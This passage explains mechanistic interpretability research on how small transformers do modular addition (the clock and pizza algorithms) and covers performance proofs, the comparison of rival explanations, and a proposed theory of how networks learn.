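### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the hours start again after twelve. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add the rest correctly too.

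They worked out its algorithm from the weights and activations:

1. Turn each input into an angle. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It represents b in the same way.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
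4. Add up the results for several frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

The cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

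Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the network. The loss in this table measures how little probability the network gives to the right answer, so lower is better. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the outputs with the formula, fitted to the five frequencies | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP that carry the five cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
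| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The network did slightly better without the parts the explanation leaves out. This is unusually strong evidence, because the parts named in the explanation were both necessary and sufficient.

### The clock and the pizza

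Another algorithm can use the same circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the one above the clock. They studied addition with a modulus of 59 and found that some networks instead seemed to average the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction depends on the sum of the inputs, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. The network can find the sum by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza. Each answer's score is

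|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference.

The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, cannot compute every sum from a single circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint does not distinguish the two sums. The network therefore has to use several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

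Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness with an intervention. In a network whose attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight, they removed all but one circle. It then got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs, which is the result expected from the clock formula.

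Removing a frequency should damage either kind of network, because both algorithms depend on it. An ablation can therefore show that a frequency is necessary, but not which algorithm uses it. Zhong and colleagues could design a better experiment because they had a formula for each algorithm and could see where the two differed.

### Whether there are two algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

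A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be divided up in this way. The networks do something similar with circles. Each unit responds to the right answer and to numbers near it on that unit's circle. A number has different neighbours on circles with different frequencies, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times as large. The numbers of frequencies they found in trained networks followed the same pattern.

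In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values entering the MLP units in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. In both networks, the values for a given frequency formed a flat disc, as expected if a network uses the pizza method. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. In networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, the values formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut.

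This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share an early stage. But Zhong and colleagues found that the scores for the right answers depended much more on the difference between the inputs in one network than in the other, so the networks might process the same disc differently at a later stage. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two also depends on the level of detail. The description "combine several circles so that only the right answer fits them all" applies to all these networks, but it does not predict which sums a network will get wrong when it has only one circle left.

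### What the mathematics of the task supplied

Researchers used interventions to test these explanations after coming up with them by other means. Nobody would think to remove "frequency 14" without first looking for waves in the weights, and mathematicians already knew that waves are a natural way to describe addition on a circle. Jonas and Kording had no such guide when they disabled a microprocessor's transistors one by one.

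Researchers can misjudge a network's algorithm if they use the wrong mathematics, as happened with modular multiplication. Networks learn this task too, but their weights seemed to contain nearly every frequency, which suggested a much less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to describing the weights with waves suited to addition. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to be adding on a circle again.

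The mathematics also let researchers predict a precise value for every input and every possible answer, so they could measure how well each formula fitted. They could not use it to tell which method a particular network had learned, because the clock and the pizza both give correct sums. Only experiments and a study of the weights could distinguish the two. Knowing the mathematics of addition is therefore much less than having a theory of the mechanism, although it greatly helped researchers find one.

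### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation can also help prove how accurate a network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do so by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

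One can prove the accuracy of such a network by trying all 16.8 million inputs, which takes a lot of computing but no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
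| Also use the details of how attention works | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to cover the worst case for everything the explanation omits. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that gives the unexplained parts their most harmful possible values. An ordinary ablation shows only that one particular replacement is harmless. Small unexplained errors can also add up across a network's parts, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction, even if this never happens. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for testing any mechanistic explanation, but notes that researchers have to trade the strength of the guarantee against the length of the proof.

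The demand for a proof exposed a gap in the account of modular addition. According to Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, earlier researchers had described what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how it turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP in pizza networks approximates an integral. In

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

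where φ runs from −π to π, each unit supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and the network adds the rectangles together. Mathematicians can calculate how far such a sum may differ from the true integral, so Yip and colleagues could limit the layer's error without trying every pair of inputs.

Researchers can also use proofs to compare rival explanations. Two groups had published different accounts of how networks combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both groups had missed, and proposed an explanation that brings the two accounts closer together. For permutations of five items, they used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of their networks, about three times faster than by trying every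 input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

A false explanation can lead only to a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the proof checks everything against the actual weights. A strong guarantee is therefore good evidence that an explanation captures something real about the network, though a different explanation might lead to an equally strong guarantee. For more than half of these networks, the new explanation also fell short of 95 per cent, so it was probably incomplete.

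### Whether one explanation is enough

A pragmatist would accept several explanations of the same network as long as each lets people predict and control it, a view Méloux and colleagues take seriously. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations, and physicists use both without needing an experiment to decide between them. On this view, researchers should say what an explanation is for and judge it by whether it serves that purpose. When Makelov and colleagues criticised patches that work through normally inactive pathways, supporters of distributed alignment search similarly replied that such a patch is still useful if it predicts and changes the output.

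Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that mechanistic interpretability has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which is mostly interested in interventions that solve particular problems.

The pragmatic reply works well for "OR and not AND" and "not (AND or neither)", which always give the same answer. It is less convincing when two explanations match only on the cases tested. The two interpretations of the invented exclusive-or network fitted every ordinary run but gave different predictions for every swap that mixed values from different rows of the table. The clock and the pizza both predict the right sums when a network has enough circles, but their predictions differ when it has only one.

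Researchers can test a modular addition network on every pair of numbers, but they can't test a language model on every prompt. Two explanations of why the model refuses a request might give the same predictions for a thousand prompts and different predictions for the next one. A pragmatist can correctly answer that the explanations were then never equally good at prediction, but this doesn't help anyone choose between them before finding a prompt where their predictions differ.

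Control may also require knowing about the rivals, since disabling one circuit will not remove a behaviour if another acts as a backup.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing an explanation by asking a narrower question. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without saying what it is. The test uses variants of each network, made by altering parts outside its circuit. If the two networks use different algorithms, the activations of one network's variants should resemble one another more than they resemble those of the other network's variants. If they use the same algorithm, the two sets should be indistinguishable. The score runs from 0, when the sets can always be told apart, to 1, when they never can.

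The first test used networks with hand-built algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two used counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with one another. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting algorithms compared with counting ones scored only 0.01.

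The researchers then compared how language models choose the right name at the end of a sentence. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If the test is reliable, someone could learn how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters does this task by studying one with 160 million.

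The method still depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If a network has many perfect circuits, a part may be outside one and inside another, and the choice of circuit could affect the result.

### A theory of how networks learn

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that explains why training produces the networks it does. They propose to call it learning mechanics and think parts of it already exist. For example, mathematicians can describe exactly how some simplified networks train, and simple laws predict how performance improves with size. Networks that differ in design and training data also often develop similar activations.

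Such a theory could help choose between rival explanations by showing which ones training is likely to produce. In modular addition, for example, McCracken and colleagues report that theorists proved a result about certain simple networks: the gap between right and wrong answers is largest when each unit follows a wave of one frequency and every frequency is present. This gives a reason to expect waves before anyone intervenes on a network. A theory might also show when common assumptions, such as the linear representation hypothesis, hold.

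Nanda and colleagues had already used their explanation to study training. Their network memorised its training pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data, but did badly on new pairs for thousands more passes before suddenly learning to add them. They measured how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies, and found that the circular algorithm had been developing gradually long before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when training removed what the network had memorised. Someone who looked only at the finished network, or only at its accuracy, would not have discovered this.

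Simon and colleagues acknowledge that many people doubt such a theory is possible, because researchers have looked for one for decades and the networks theorists understand are far simpler than large language models. They reply that large networks have only recently given researchers so much to measure. They also point out that theories of small parts of the problem are already useful, for instance in choosing a large network's learning rate from tests on small ones.

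They do not expect the theory to replace interpretability, because it would be too low-level to explain what a network's activations mean and would mostly describe typical behaviour. It might predict that networks of a certain design usually learn the pizza algorithm, but finding out whether a particular network had done so would still take an experiment on that network.
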